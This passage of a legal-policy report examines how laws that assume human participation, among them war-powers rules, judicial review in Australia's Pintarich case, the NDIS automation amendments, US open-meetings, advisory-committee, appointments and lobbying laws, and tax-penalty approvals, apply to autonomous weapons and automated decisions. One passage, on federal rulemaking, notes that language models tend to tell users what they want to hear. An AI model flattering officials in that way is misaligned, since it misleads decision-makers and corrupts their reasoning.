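Congress could also require a person to take part in each use of lethal force. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, proposed a law giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the delay if the mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The law would exempt defensive systems that must react at once, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles.

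ARI bases its five-second minimum on research into situational awareness, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. In less than about three seconds, people cannot form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and they gain little after about seven. ARI accepts that five seconds doesn't guarantee real judgment, but its own military evidence suggests that the minimum is too low. In 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after its operator had less than ten seconds to react. ARI argues that the difference between automatic and manual control becomes meaningless in such a short time, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of five seconds.

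The proposal also has a different purpose from the War Powers Resolution. A person who approves each strike may catch a mistaken target, but that person can work from Nevada, and the approval doesn't tell Congress that a war has begun. The waiver comes closer to the Resolution's purpose, because Congress would get notice when a commander removed the human delay.

### Germany and Britain

Germany's rule is stricter than the United States', and its wording is even more plainly about people. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the government needs the Bundestag's consent before it deploys armed forces abroad. The act defines a deployment as one in which soldiers are involved in armed operations or are expected to be. The government's request must state the maximum number of soldiers. For an autonomous vessel that number would be zero, and it is unclear whether the government would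 have to make a request.

German courts have read the requirement for parliamentary consent broadly. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the government should have sought consent in 2003 for German crews on unarmed NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey, because the crews could expect to be drawn into the Iraq war. The requirement can therefore apply even when soldiers carry no weapons. But these aircraft had soldiers on board, and the ruling doesn't show how the court would treat an aircraft without them.

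Britain has only a convention, recorded in the government's 2011 Cabinet Manual, that the House of Commons should have an opportunity to debate the matter "before troops were committed", except in an emergency. Governments have not limited this to ground troops. In August 2013 David Cameron asked the Commons to support strikes on Syria, lost by 285 votes to 272, and dropped the plan. Two years later a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where the Commons had still not approved military action. Cameron told MPs afterwards and justified the strike as self-defence. The case does not prove that the absence of a pilot made the difference, since Theresa May also sent crewed aircraft to bomb Syria in 2018 without a prior vote. Governments can easily bypass the convention with or without a pilot, because it has an emergency exception and no court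 will enforce it.

### Casualties and public support

If voters care mainly about their own side's dead, removing soldiers weakens the political restraint on war as well as the legal one. The classic evidence is John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), which used polls to show that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time total US casualties rose tenfold. This is a correlation, and casualties may not explain the whole decline, because the wars also grew longer and victory looked less likely as casualties rose. In *Success Matters* (2005), Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued from polls about Iraq that Americans tolerate deaths much better when they expect to win.

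Experiments can separate these causes. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the president could either continue a ground invasion, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or bomb a city and kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to force a surrender. The bombing was preferred by 67% of respondents when it was conventional and 56% when it was nuclear. Most were thus willing to kill many foreign civilians to save a smaller number of American soldiers. But the imagined war had already begun, so the experiment doesn't show that reducing the risk to soldiers makes people more willing to start one.

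James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke directly tested the effect of drones on public support for force in survey experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They found that drones affected Americans' support, but that the effect was more qualified than critics of drone warfare had assumed. Taken together, this research makes it plausible that uncrewed weapons make fighting politically easier, but it doesn't establish by how much, or whether this affects presidents' decisions.

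### Whether better wording would change anything

Sceptics reply that the Resolution fails because nobody enforces it. Their best evidence is the Iran war, where a better definition of hostilities would not have helped Congress. Americans were dying, and the president had already called the fighting hostilities. According to Schiff's draft U.S. Senate resolution, the president did not ask for the 30-day extension, and after the June vote he ordered strikes on hundreds more Iranian targets. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, attributes the Resolution's failure to presidents who act alone and courts that have retreated.

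Courts have legal grounds for staying out of these disputes. When members of Congress sued over Yugoslavia in 1999, the trial judge held that legislators could sue only in the clearest cases, where the president had nullified a vote and the two branches had reached a genuine impasse. The June 2026 vote on Iran comes closer to meeting that test than anything in the Yugoslavia case, though a court might still say that Congress could have cut off funding. DeFazio's House bill would let any member sue and bar judges from dismissing the case as a political question. Judges might not accept this, because the limits on who can sue come partly from the Constitution.

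A wider definition would also leave the president's constitutional argument intact, because Congress can amend the Resolution but not the executive's reading of the Constitution. Ravert (2026), in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*, notes that in 2011 the Office of Legal Counsel did not consider the Libya operation a "war" requiring Congress's approval, partly because it did not expose US personnel to "significant risk". Under that reading, whether an operation counts as a war also depends on the danger to soldiers.

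The definition of hostilities still matters, because the fast procedure that lets a Senate minority force a vote applies only while US forces are in hostilities. In January 2026 Senate Republicans set aside a resolution on Venezuela by arguing that US forces were not then fighting there. A definition that included remote force would make that argument harder to use during a drone campaign, though the resolution could still fail. Bloomberg Government's *Cuba War Powers* (2026) counted an April vote on Cuba as this Congress's seventh attempt to restrict military action in the Caribbean alone.

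Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, which may change the politics, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, calculates that they will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a veto. He expects them to need bills that the president would be less willing to veto. A new definition of hostilities could be passed as a section of the annual defence act, as the 2023 duty to report attacks was.

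## Government decisions that no official made

A person who thinks a public body has acted unlawfully can ask a court to check, a process called judicial review. This right often depends on there being a "decision". Australia's main statute on the subject, the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977*, has separate routes for challenging a decision, conduct related to making one, and a failure to make one. It also lets people obtain the reasons for a decision.

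The statute was written when people made every decision. An automated decision, which a computer program produces about a person or firm, may not have been made by anyone, even if an official reviews it later. An agency can therefore argue that a computer's output is not a "decision", just as a president can argue that drones are not "armed forces". Australia's tax agency won with this argument in the Federal Court case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

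### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed A$1,156,787.72, made up of about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who had the legal power to grant it in full.

The two men spoke by phone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with", and asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank. According to Celantano's note of the call, the office wanted the tax paid in full while it considered the interest. Celantano entered data into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced a letter under a Deputy Commissioner's name. Celantano did not read it before it went out.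 The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter.

Pintarich's bank lent him money on the basis of the letter, and he paid the full amount on the last permitted day. In February Celantano told the accountant that the office was still considering the interest. In May 2015 the office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded another A$344,604.90. It later explained that it had issued the letter "in error", and in May 2016 it agreed to waive part of the interest.

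Pintarich asked the court to set aside the 2016 decision. He argued that the office had already waived nearly all the interest in December 2014, so it had no power left to use. Both sides accepted that he would win if the letter was, or recorded, a decision to waive the interest.

### The mental-process test and the dissent

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. But Pintarich still lost, because they held that a decision to waive interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had not reached a conclusion about the interest. He believed, wrongly, that he could not waive more than A$75,000, and he kept working on the request for months after the letter went out.

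The *Pintarich* majority took this test from a 1999 refugee case about when it becomes too late to reconsider a decision. A tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to the registry, and the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments later that day. Nobody doubted that the member had thought about the case, so the judge did not have to address that question. The judge described a decision as a conclusion followed by an act that makes it final, and the majority saw no reason not to apply that description to waiving interest.

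There is a good argument for the majority's view. The tax statute lets the Commissioner waive this kind of interest only if "satisfied" of certain things, such as that special circumstances make a waiver fair and reasonable. If a wrongly completed template were enough, the public could lose A$335,000 without anyone having considered whether that was fair. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair to Pintarich, but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

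Justice Kerr disagreed, writing that the usual account of a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" because government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A letter from the tax office, generated by the officer handling the request, would pass this test, while a tax demand from a dog catcher would fail. Kerr compared the letter to one that an officer dictates and then signs without checking, missing a typing mistake. He also found it artificial that the tax office treated the letter's payment deadline as a real decision but disowned what it conveyed about interest.

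Kerr's argument about who should bear the risk is stronger, because the agency knows whether its officer thought about a case and the person who receives the letter cannot find out. The majority replied that an agency would usually need evidence to disown a letter, but in this case much of the evidence was the officer's own account. Kerr's approach also would not bind the government to every computer error. Australian law sometimes allows an agency to remake a decision that contained a serious legal error, and the tax office could have argued that the letter was such a decision but chose not to.

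The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, so the majority's test stands. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity and questioned the majority's belief that such cases would be rare. A senior tax official told senators that the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

### What the test means for people whom a program harms

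Pintarich wanted the letter to count as a decision because it favoured him. But suppose a program cancels a woman's disability payment overnight, no official has looked at her case, and no statute covers automated decisions. Under the majority's test, nobody has made a decision, so she may be unable to challenge the cancellation as one or demand reasons for it. She may also lose the cheaper option of appealing to a tribunal, since tribunals generally review decisions too.

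But if nobody decided to cancel the payment, the agency also cannot easily claim that the cancellation was lawful, and she could ask a court to declare that it still owes her the money. If the program had instead rejected her application, she could argue that the agency had failed to decide it, and ask the court to order an official to do so. The Constitution and the Judiciary Act 1903 also let courts make orders against federal officers, and these orders do not always require a "decision". She could complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman without going to court.

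Private-law claims are less promising. On appeal, Pintarich tried to add arguments that the letter was a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. All three judges refused, because the tax office might have called different evidence had he raised them at trial. They did not rule that the arguments were wrong, but Australian courts seldom let an official's assurance prevent the later use of a statutory power.

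Courts may also be more willing to find that a decision was made when somebody needs one to get a review. In a 2015 case from Western Australia, two organisations applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The local council approved one application, and the court held that it had refused the other by doing so, even if nobody had considered refusing it. The *Pintarich* majority distinguished this case because it was about access to review, and accepted that the mental-process test might not suit every issue.

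*Pintarich* therefore doesn't put automated decisions beyond the reach of the Australian courts, but it does mean that people cannot safely rely on a favourable letter. Those who receive an unfavourable one may have to argue that there is a decision to review before a court will consider whether it was right, and someone who has just lost a disability payment may not be able to afford the legal costs.

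### Deeming provisions

Parliament can avoid the argument with a deeming provision, such as section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The section allows the Secretary, who heads the department, to arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the Secretary's control, and says a program's decision "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". With a clause like this, the woman in the example can challenge the cancellation as the Secretary's decision and ask the Secretary for reasons.

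Provisions authorising computer decisions have become common. Huggins cites a count of 29 in July 2017, and Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, put the number at 46 by 2024. They complained that Parliament had added the provisions piecemeal, many without safeguards.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the federal government's bills, now advises departments on these clauses. Under OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), last updated on 5 March, a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority. The clause must set out which decisions the system can make and name a human being, by position or title, who has "ultimate responsibility" for them. This is usually the minister or the head of the agency. The note also allows the agency itself to be named if it is a separate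 legal entity, which seems inconsistent with requiring a human being.

OPC is more cautious about decisions that need judgment, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made "reasonable efforts". It says departments should get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a clause that covers such decisions. One danger is that a program will apply fixed criteria to cases that the law requires someone to consider individually. The note is guidance and does not bind Parliament.

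As in the town with the clearance rule, naming an official gives people someone to challenge but doesn't make anyone think about the case. If the woman whose payment stopped asks for reasons, the department can only reconstruct what the program did. A court can still check whether the program applied the law correctly, but it will find it harder to review whether the decision-maker considered anything unusual about her, because nobody looked at her case.

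Treating a program's answer as the Secretary's loses very little for some decisions. Brennan and colleagues imagine a benefit that goes to everyone listed as a citizen in a particular database. A clerk who looked up the name would exercise no judgment, so a program can do the job at least as well. But if the law reserved the benefit for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, someone would have to assess each applicant's circumstances, and treating the program's answer as the Secretary's would not supply that assessment.

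Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, went wrong even though section 6A was already in force. From 2015 to 2019 the government calculated people's average fortnightly income from yearly tax data and demanded repayment if it did not match what they had reported. The law required proof of what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight, which an average could not provide. In 2017 a Senate committee criticised the scheme's "fundamental lack of procedural fairness". Tribunal members ruled against the method in individual cases, but the department did not appeal and kept using it. A Royal Commission concluded in July 2023 that the scheme had been unlawful. The main fault was that the government applied an unlawful method to a very large number of people, and the right to challenge one debt at a time did not stop it.

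### Automated discretion in disability insurance

In 2026 Parliament went further than the usual deeming provision. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). On 14 May the government introduced a bill to slow the growth of the scheme's costs. The bill also let the agency that runs the scheme automate its decisions.

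The bill covered what it called an "evaluative determination". iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that this includes exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind. Forming a state of mind is included because statutes often allow an official to act only if the official "is satisfied" that something is true, and an ordinary deeming provision may leave it unclear whether a program's output can meet that condition. The bill removed this doubt for the provisions it covered, in effect removing the *Pintarich* majority's requirement of a mental process.

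Brennan and colleagues, of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, analysed the bill as the government introduced it. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let computers make discretionary decisions. The bill listed some provisions that the agency could automate, and the minister could add any others under the Act. If an added provision involved judgment, the minister only had to be satisfied that adding it was "appropriate". They argued that the government could, in theory, automate the whole scheme.

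Brennan and colleagues also objected to how the bill dealt with mistakes. The agency's chief executive could replace a computer's decision that was not "correct or preferable", but could not delegate this power, so staff who noticed a wrong decision apparently could not correct it themselves. The chief executive would have to write a standard operating procedure for automating decisions that involve judgment, but Parliament could not veto it. They also argued that the bill contained hidden limits on people's rights to internal and external review.

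The government had a practical case for more automation. The agency handles about 660,000 claims a day, and according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), checking every claim before payment is not currently feasible. The original memorandum presented human oversight of the final decision as a check on computers, but Brennan and colleagues found nothing in the bill that required staff to provide it. They noted that every example of automation in the memorandum involved rejecting a claim, where a mistake does the most harm.

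The Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) described the power as covering "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". The government might use it only for such tasks, but the bill as introduced allowed much more. On 1 July the House of Representatives added a requirement that the agency publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, but this requirement doesn't give staff the power to overrule the computer.

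The Senate made the last round of changes on 18 August. The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no further limits on automation, but it includes a safeguard that addresses one of Robodebt's failings. The agency must tell people that they owe a debt and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money.

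Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The automation provisions took effect seven days later.

### Plans for a general law

The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended one legal framework for automation across government and a body to monitor it. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from late 2024 but had published no conclusions by the end of May 2026, according to Brennan and colleagues. The government has since asked the Attorney-General to lead the work as one of its five AI safety priorities, iTnews reported.

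Aged care has added to the pressure for a general law. A computer tool used information collected by human assessors to classify how much support older people would receive. The assessors could not override the result, even when people whose health had worsened received a lower classification. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool, and the government later agreed to a narrower change.

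On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill covering all federal departments and agencies. It would require them to disclose where they use automation, let people override high-risk decisions and provide a fast right to review. Chaney said in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the government's change for aged care applied only to "clearly incorrect" results. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she told Parliament that the government had accepted the Royal Commission's two recommendations but had not carried them out. Her bill cannot pass the House without the government's votes.

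The override would give a person the power to reach a different answer, which deeming provisions do not. Somebody would still have to notice that the answer was wrong, so disclosure matters. iTnews reported that the Australian information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. A separate disclosure duty under privacy law begins on 10 December 2026.

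### German and British rules

Under German law, by contrast, whether an administrative act exists doesn't depend on what the officer privately intended. An administrative act is a measure by which a public authority settles an individual case with legal effect outside the authority, and it takes effect with the content that the authority communicates. If a German tax office had sent Pintarich's letter, and the letter counted as an administrative act, the office could not simply have denied making a decision. It would probably have had to correct or withdraw the act under rules that limit when it can do so.

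Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a machine to issue administrative acts without human involvement on two conditions. A legal provision must permit the automation, and the law must leave the authority no discretion and no room for its own assessment of the case. A program could therefore issue a permit that the law guarantees to anyone who meets fixed criteria, but it could not decide whether an applicant deserves an exception.

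This limit is much tighter than Australia's, but it applies only to fully automated acts, so an authority can avoid it by having an official confirm what the program proposes. It also does not cover taxes or social benefits, which have their own procedural codes. Those codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A disability payment would normally fall under the social code, so for such payments German law differs less from Australia's than section 35a alone would suggest.

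Britain authorised computer decisions on social security much earlier. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows the Secretary of State's decisions to be made by an official or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The official is responsible for running the computer but is not treated as having made its decision. The decision still belongs to the minister, so a claimant keeps the usual rights of appeal. Unlike section 35a, section 2 has no exception for discretionary decisions.

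| Law | The official's role | Whether a program can exercise discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Typical Australian deeming provision | The law treats the official as having made the decision | Depends on the wording, and OPC advises caution |
| Australian disability-insurance bill, as introduced in 2026 | The chief executive arranges the automation and can replace its decisions | Yes, under the provisions it lists or the minister adds |
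| German Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | None in the individual case | No |
| British Social Security Act 1998, section 2 | An officer is responsible for operating the computer | The section does not exclude it |

Only the German rule tries to keep human thought in the decisions that need it. This requires somebody to separate decisions that involve discretion from those that don't, and the wording of a statute can make this hard. A test such as "reasonable efforts" plainly needs judgment, but an agency can turn it into a checklist of five phone calls and then argue that there is nothing left to judge. Under the NDIS amendments, for example, the agency must show that it made "reasonable attempts" to contact a participant before it can suspend their plan for failing to respond. This now means at least five attempts, with the first and last three to four months apart, and a program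 can count them. The rule also excludes attempts made while the person was in hospital or homeless, but a program can take this into account only if somebody has recorded it.

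## Agency rules that count officials, members and meetings

Four US procedural laws depend on people taking part in government. One applies when enough commissioners deliberate together, another when a group gives advice, a third when an officer exercises power, and the fourth when an individual spends enough time lobbying. No court is known to have applied any of them to an AI system, so answers about AI have to come from the wording of the laws and from older cases about people.

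Suppose a five-member federal commission is considering a rule that would require portable heaters to switch off when they tip over. Each member asks the same AI system for advice, and the members never discuss the heaters with each other. They then vote in writing, four to one, to adopt the rule.

### Whether the commissioners held a meeting

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 covers agencies run by two or more members, most of whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Such an agency must normally announce its meetings a week ahead and hold them in public, unless one of ten exemptions applies. People can then hear the doubts and disagreements that a published decision may leave out. The Act defines a meeting as deliberations that lead to the joint conduct of official business and involve at least "the number of individual agency members required to take action", which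 is three in the example.

The heater commissioners almost certainly didn't hold a meeting, since no three of them deliberated together, and their written vote didn't require one. A federal appeals court held in 1978 that the Act lets commissioners vote on circulated papers, and in 1984 the Supreme Court read "meeting" to exclude informal discussions that only clarify the issues. Consulting the same AI system looks much like reading the same staff memo alone, which commissioners have always been free to do.

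The answer is less certain if the system stores what each member says and shares it with the others. It might inform the third member that two colleagues would support the rule if manufacturers had two years to comply. The members would then be bargaining through the system. A challenger could argue that this is deliberation, because the definition doesn't require the members to be in one room. But commissioners' aides already carry such messages, and critics complained about it long before AI. The Brown Act, California's open-meetings law for local government, expressly prohibits a majority from deliberating through a series of communications, "directly or through intermediaries". The federal Act has no such wording, and AI makes this gap easier to use. A system that logs its conversations might leave better evidence of the bargaining than aides do.

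### Whether the system is a committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a committee, panel "or other similar group" to get advice. The group must have a charter, open its meetings to the public and fairly balance its members' points of view. These rules make it harder for an industry to advise its regulator in private. For example, the commission could not fill an advisory panel on heaters with heater makers and close the meetings.

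One AI system is not ordinarily a group. In a 1993 case about Hillary Clinton's health-care task force, a federal appeals court said the Act covers people who advise as a group, and the court looked for an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. The commission could come closer to meeting these criteria by running ten AI agents, telling some to argue for manufacturers and others for people whose homes have burned down, and asking them for a joint recommendation. The agents would have a structure and a purpose, but a court would probably not count them as members, because the Act is written for members who can attend meetings and claim travel expenses.

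The public would still lose some openness, because it can see who sits on a panel but would not learn who wrote the AI system's instructions or what they were. This openness can already be lost without AI. The same court held in 1990 that the Act did not cover an expert panel that a contractor ran for the Food and Drug Administration. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives people the right to request the records, but an exemption lets agencies withhold much of their internal advice.

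Relying on a single adviser can also make the decision worse. If the system misreads the accident data, all five members may receive the same error. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, notes that language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so each commissioner might instead become more confident of a different opinion. A balanced committee that met in public would be more likely to expose either problem.

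### Officers who exercise significant authority

The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how the government fills its more powerful posts. The president appoints officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress can let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint "inferior" officers. This makes someone answerable for choosing the people who exercise federal power.

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this clause to the in-house judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff, not the commissioners, had chosen the judge who heard a fraud case against Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser. The Court held that someone is an officer if they have a continuing position established by law and exercise "significant authority". The judges qualified because they took testimony, ruled on evidence and issued decisions that became final if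 the SEC declined to review them. Lucia won a new hearing before a different, properly appointed official.

Replacing such a judge with an AI system probably wouldn't avoid the clause. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court reasoned that any "appointee" with significant authority is an officer and needs a proper appointment. If a hearing before a wrongly appointed judge is invalid, a hearing before a system that nobody can appoint should be invalid too. On this reading, automating the work would violate the clause, just as it would violate the Indian rule that only a chartered accountant can certify accounts. A government lawyer might argue that a machine holds no position and so can't be an officer. The lawyer's best support is that "appointee" doesn't describe software, and no court has rejected that argument.

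A breach is harder to find when an officer stays in place. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a subsidy fund for telephone and internet services because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. By the same logic, a properly appointed judge could probably use an AI draft. A judge who signs every draft unread would satisfy the formal rule, but this raises the same doubt as when a supervisor approves a tax penalty without examining it.

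### Individuals who lobby

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 has the clearest gap of the four laws. It requires lobbying firms, and organisations that lobby for themselves, to register and report their clients, issues and spending, so that the public can see who is paying to influence the government. The duty applies only if the firm or organisation has at least one lobbyist, and there are exceptions for small sums. The Act defines a lobbyist as an "individual" who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over three months, spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. Research and drafting count towards the 20% if the person intends them for use in lobbying contacts.

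A consultant who works 100 hours for a client in a quarter and spends 30 of them, or 30%, on lobbying counts as a lobbyist. If an AI agent takes over 20 hours of the lobbying research and drafting, the consultant spends only 10 of 80 hours on lobbying, or 12.5%, and no longer counts, although congressional staff receive the same messages. If the agent instead takes over 50 hours of the consultant's other work, it raises the lobbying share to 30 of 50 hours, or 60%.

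The agent could also send the messages itself. The Act's definition of a lobbying contact includes electronic communications and doesn't specify who must send them, so the messages would count. But sending them would not make the agent a lobbyist, because a lobbyist must be an individual. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being, so an AI system could not be named as an inventor, and the word very likely means the same here. A court might attribute the messages to the consultant who set up the agent, but that would increase only the consultant's number of contacts, not the hours the consultant spent lobbying.

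Software can already create political pressure on a large scale. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry (2026) describes how Southern California's air-quality authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. The federal Act would not have covered that campaign, which was local and used a public comment process. The example shows only that the number of messages is now a poor measure of the hours people spent writing them.

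The 20% threshold was already a weak test before AI. Former politicians have long sold "strategic advice" while leaving enough of the lobbying to others to stay below it. AI would let more people do this without needing colleagues to take on the work.

### Who decided on the heater rule

Under US law, the commissioners made the decision. Four of them voted for the rule, and the Supreme Court held in 1941 that judges should not probe an official's mental processes. Courts make an exception for strong evidence of bad faith, but they have little need for anything like the mental-process test in *Pintarich*.

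The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 applies to an agency's actions regardless of how its members reached their votes. Before adopting most binding rules, an agency must publish a notice and let the public comment. The final rule must include a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, which agencies provide in an introduction called a preamble. A court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, explains in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) that courts may examine how an agency considered comments and alternatives, and how it justified a change of policy.

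Suppose an engineer sends the commission test results showing that the switch fails on thick carpet, and the final rule ignores them. A court can strike down the rule whether the AI system or an employee missed the comment. This is settled, and it is the best evidence that procedural law can still work after automation. The APA's duties don't depend on how many people write a rule, so they still apply when an AI system replaces those people.

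Skerry quotes Jordan Ascher and John Lewis, who find it plausible that the APA and its case law also require "certain forms of substantive human involvement". Skerry also quotes Tara Aida, who points out that the Act treats "the written word as a proxy for intellectual engagement". A long preamble was reasonable evidence that somebody had thought about the problem when explaining a rule took months of staff work, but it is much weaker evidence now that a model can write one in minutes.

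*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) notes that agencies must also give their real reasons and cannot make up plausible ones afterwards. The commissioners might have voted for the heater rule because the system recommended it, then asked the system to write a preamble giving fire deaths as the reason. If the preamble answers every significant comment, a court that will not ask how the commissioners reached their decision is unlikely to discover this.

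James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform make a related argument in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*. An agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. If it adopts a model's recommendation without knowing what influenced the model, it may be relying on such a factor. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to negotiate for information about training when they buy AI systems, which is difficult under the usual fast procedure for commercial products. This would only partly solve the problem, because knowing what a model was trained on would not show why it recommended a particular rule.

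The text of the APA doesn't require a person to write anything, and agency heads have always signed what junior staff drafted. Ascher accepts the comparison between AI and junior staff but concludes that people must actually review what the AI writes. In Ascher's view, agencies should produce no more AI text than their employees can check, and should not use AI where checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work by hand. Summaries of thousands of comments may fail that test unless an agency can show that the tool works, for example by comparing its summaries of old comments with what staff found at the time. Ascher presents these as principles of good management, not as rules that a court would enforce.

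### AI in federal rulemaking in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented plan to draft rules with AI is at the Department of Transportation. ProPublica reported in *Government by AI?* (2026) that more than 100 employees watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini in December 2025. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. It produced something resembling a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

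The evidence about deregulation is less clear. Goodwin and Salem write that the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, used a tool called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, and that the tool reportedly wrote all of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's deregulations. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking, considers it unclear whether the team used SweetREX at all, and the housing department has not commented. If Goodwin and Salem are right, employees had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool but could agree without explanation, which gave busy staff a reason not to look closely.

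Other uses are more modest. According to Ascher, the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments, according to a Bloomberg Law article quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. In the same article, former officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with AI.

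No court is known to have done so, or to have ruled on whether AI may draft a federal rule. The lawsuits so far are about access to records. In October 2025, Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued four agencies for failing to answer FOIA requests about AI in rulemaking (Mintz, 2025). The case was unresolved in May 2026. Student Defense (2025) sued the Education Department to find out whether the department used AI to review comments, and sued again in 2026 after further requests went unanswered.

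Official guidance doesn't fill the gap. A White House budget office memo of April 2025 encourages agencies to expand their use of AI. ACUS's *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raised concerns about the "full or partial displacement of human decision making and discretion", but ACUS can only make recommendations. Its June 2026 advice on preambles doesn't address AI drafting, though it mentions earlier advice that agencies consider discussing in preambles any contractors they used and any computer-generated comments they received.

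A 2022 law requires agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but a list can include a drafting tool without identifying the rules it helped to write. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that people can't challenge AI drafting under the APA because they don't know which rules to contest. Agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules, and readers can't reliably detect it. Challengers can still contest a rule on the grounds that the agency ignored evidence or gave bad reasons. A manufacturer that objects to the heater rule could challenge the carpet tests in court without learning that all five commissioners had consulted the same system.

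## Approvals that a person must give

An approval requirement makes an act invalid unless a specified person has approved it. Automation can weaken such a rule if the law exempts automated acts from approval, or if a person keeps approving acts while software does all the work. Congress, for example, wrote an exemption into US tax law in 1998.

### Why a supervisor approves tax penalties

If people underpay US income tax through negligence, or understate it by a large enough amount, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can add a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. An examiner can misuse this power in a negotiation. One who wants $10,000 in disputed tax could also propose a $2,000 penalty, then offer to drop it if the taxpayer pays the $10,000 without contesting it. *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026), which two taxpayers filed with the Supreme Court, quotes a 1998 Senate report's aim that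 penalties be "imposed where appropriate and not as bargaining chips".

Congress responded with section 6751(b) of the tax code. Before the IRS can assess a penalty (formally record it as owed), the immediate supervisor of "the individual" who determined it, or a more senior official, must personally approve it in writing.

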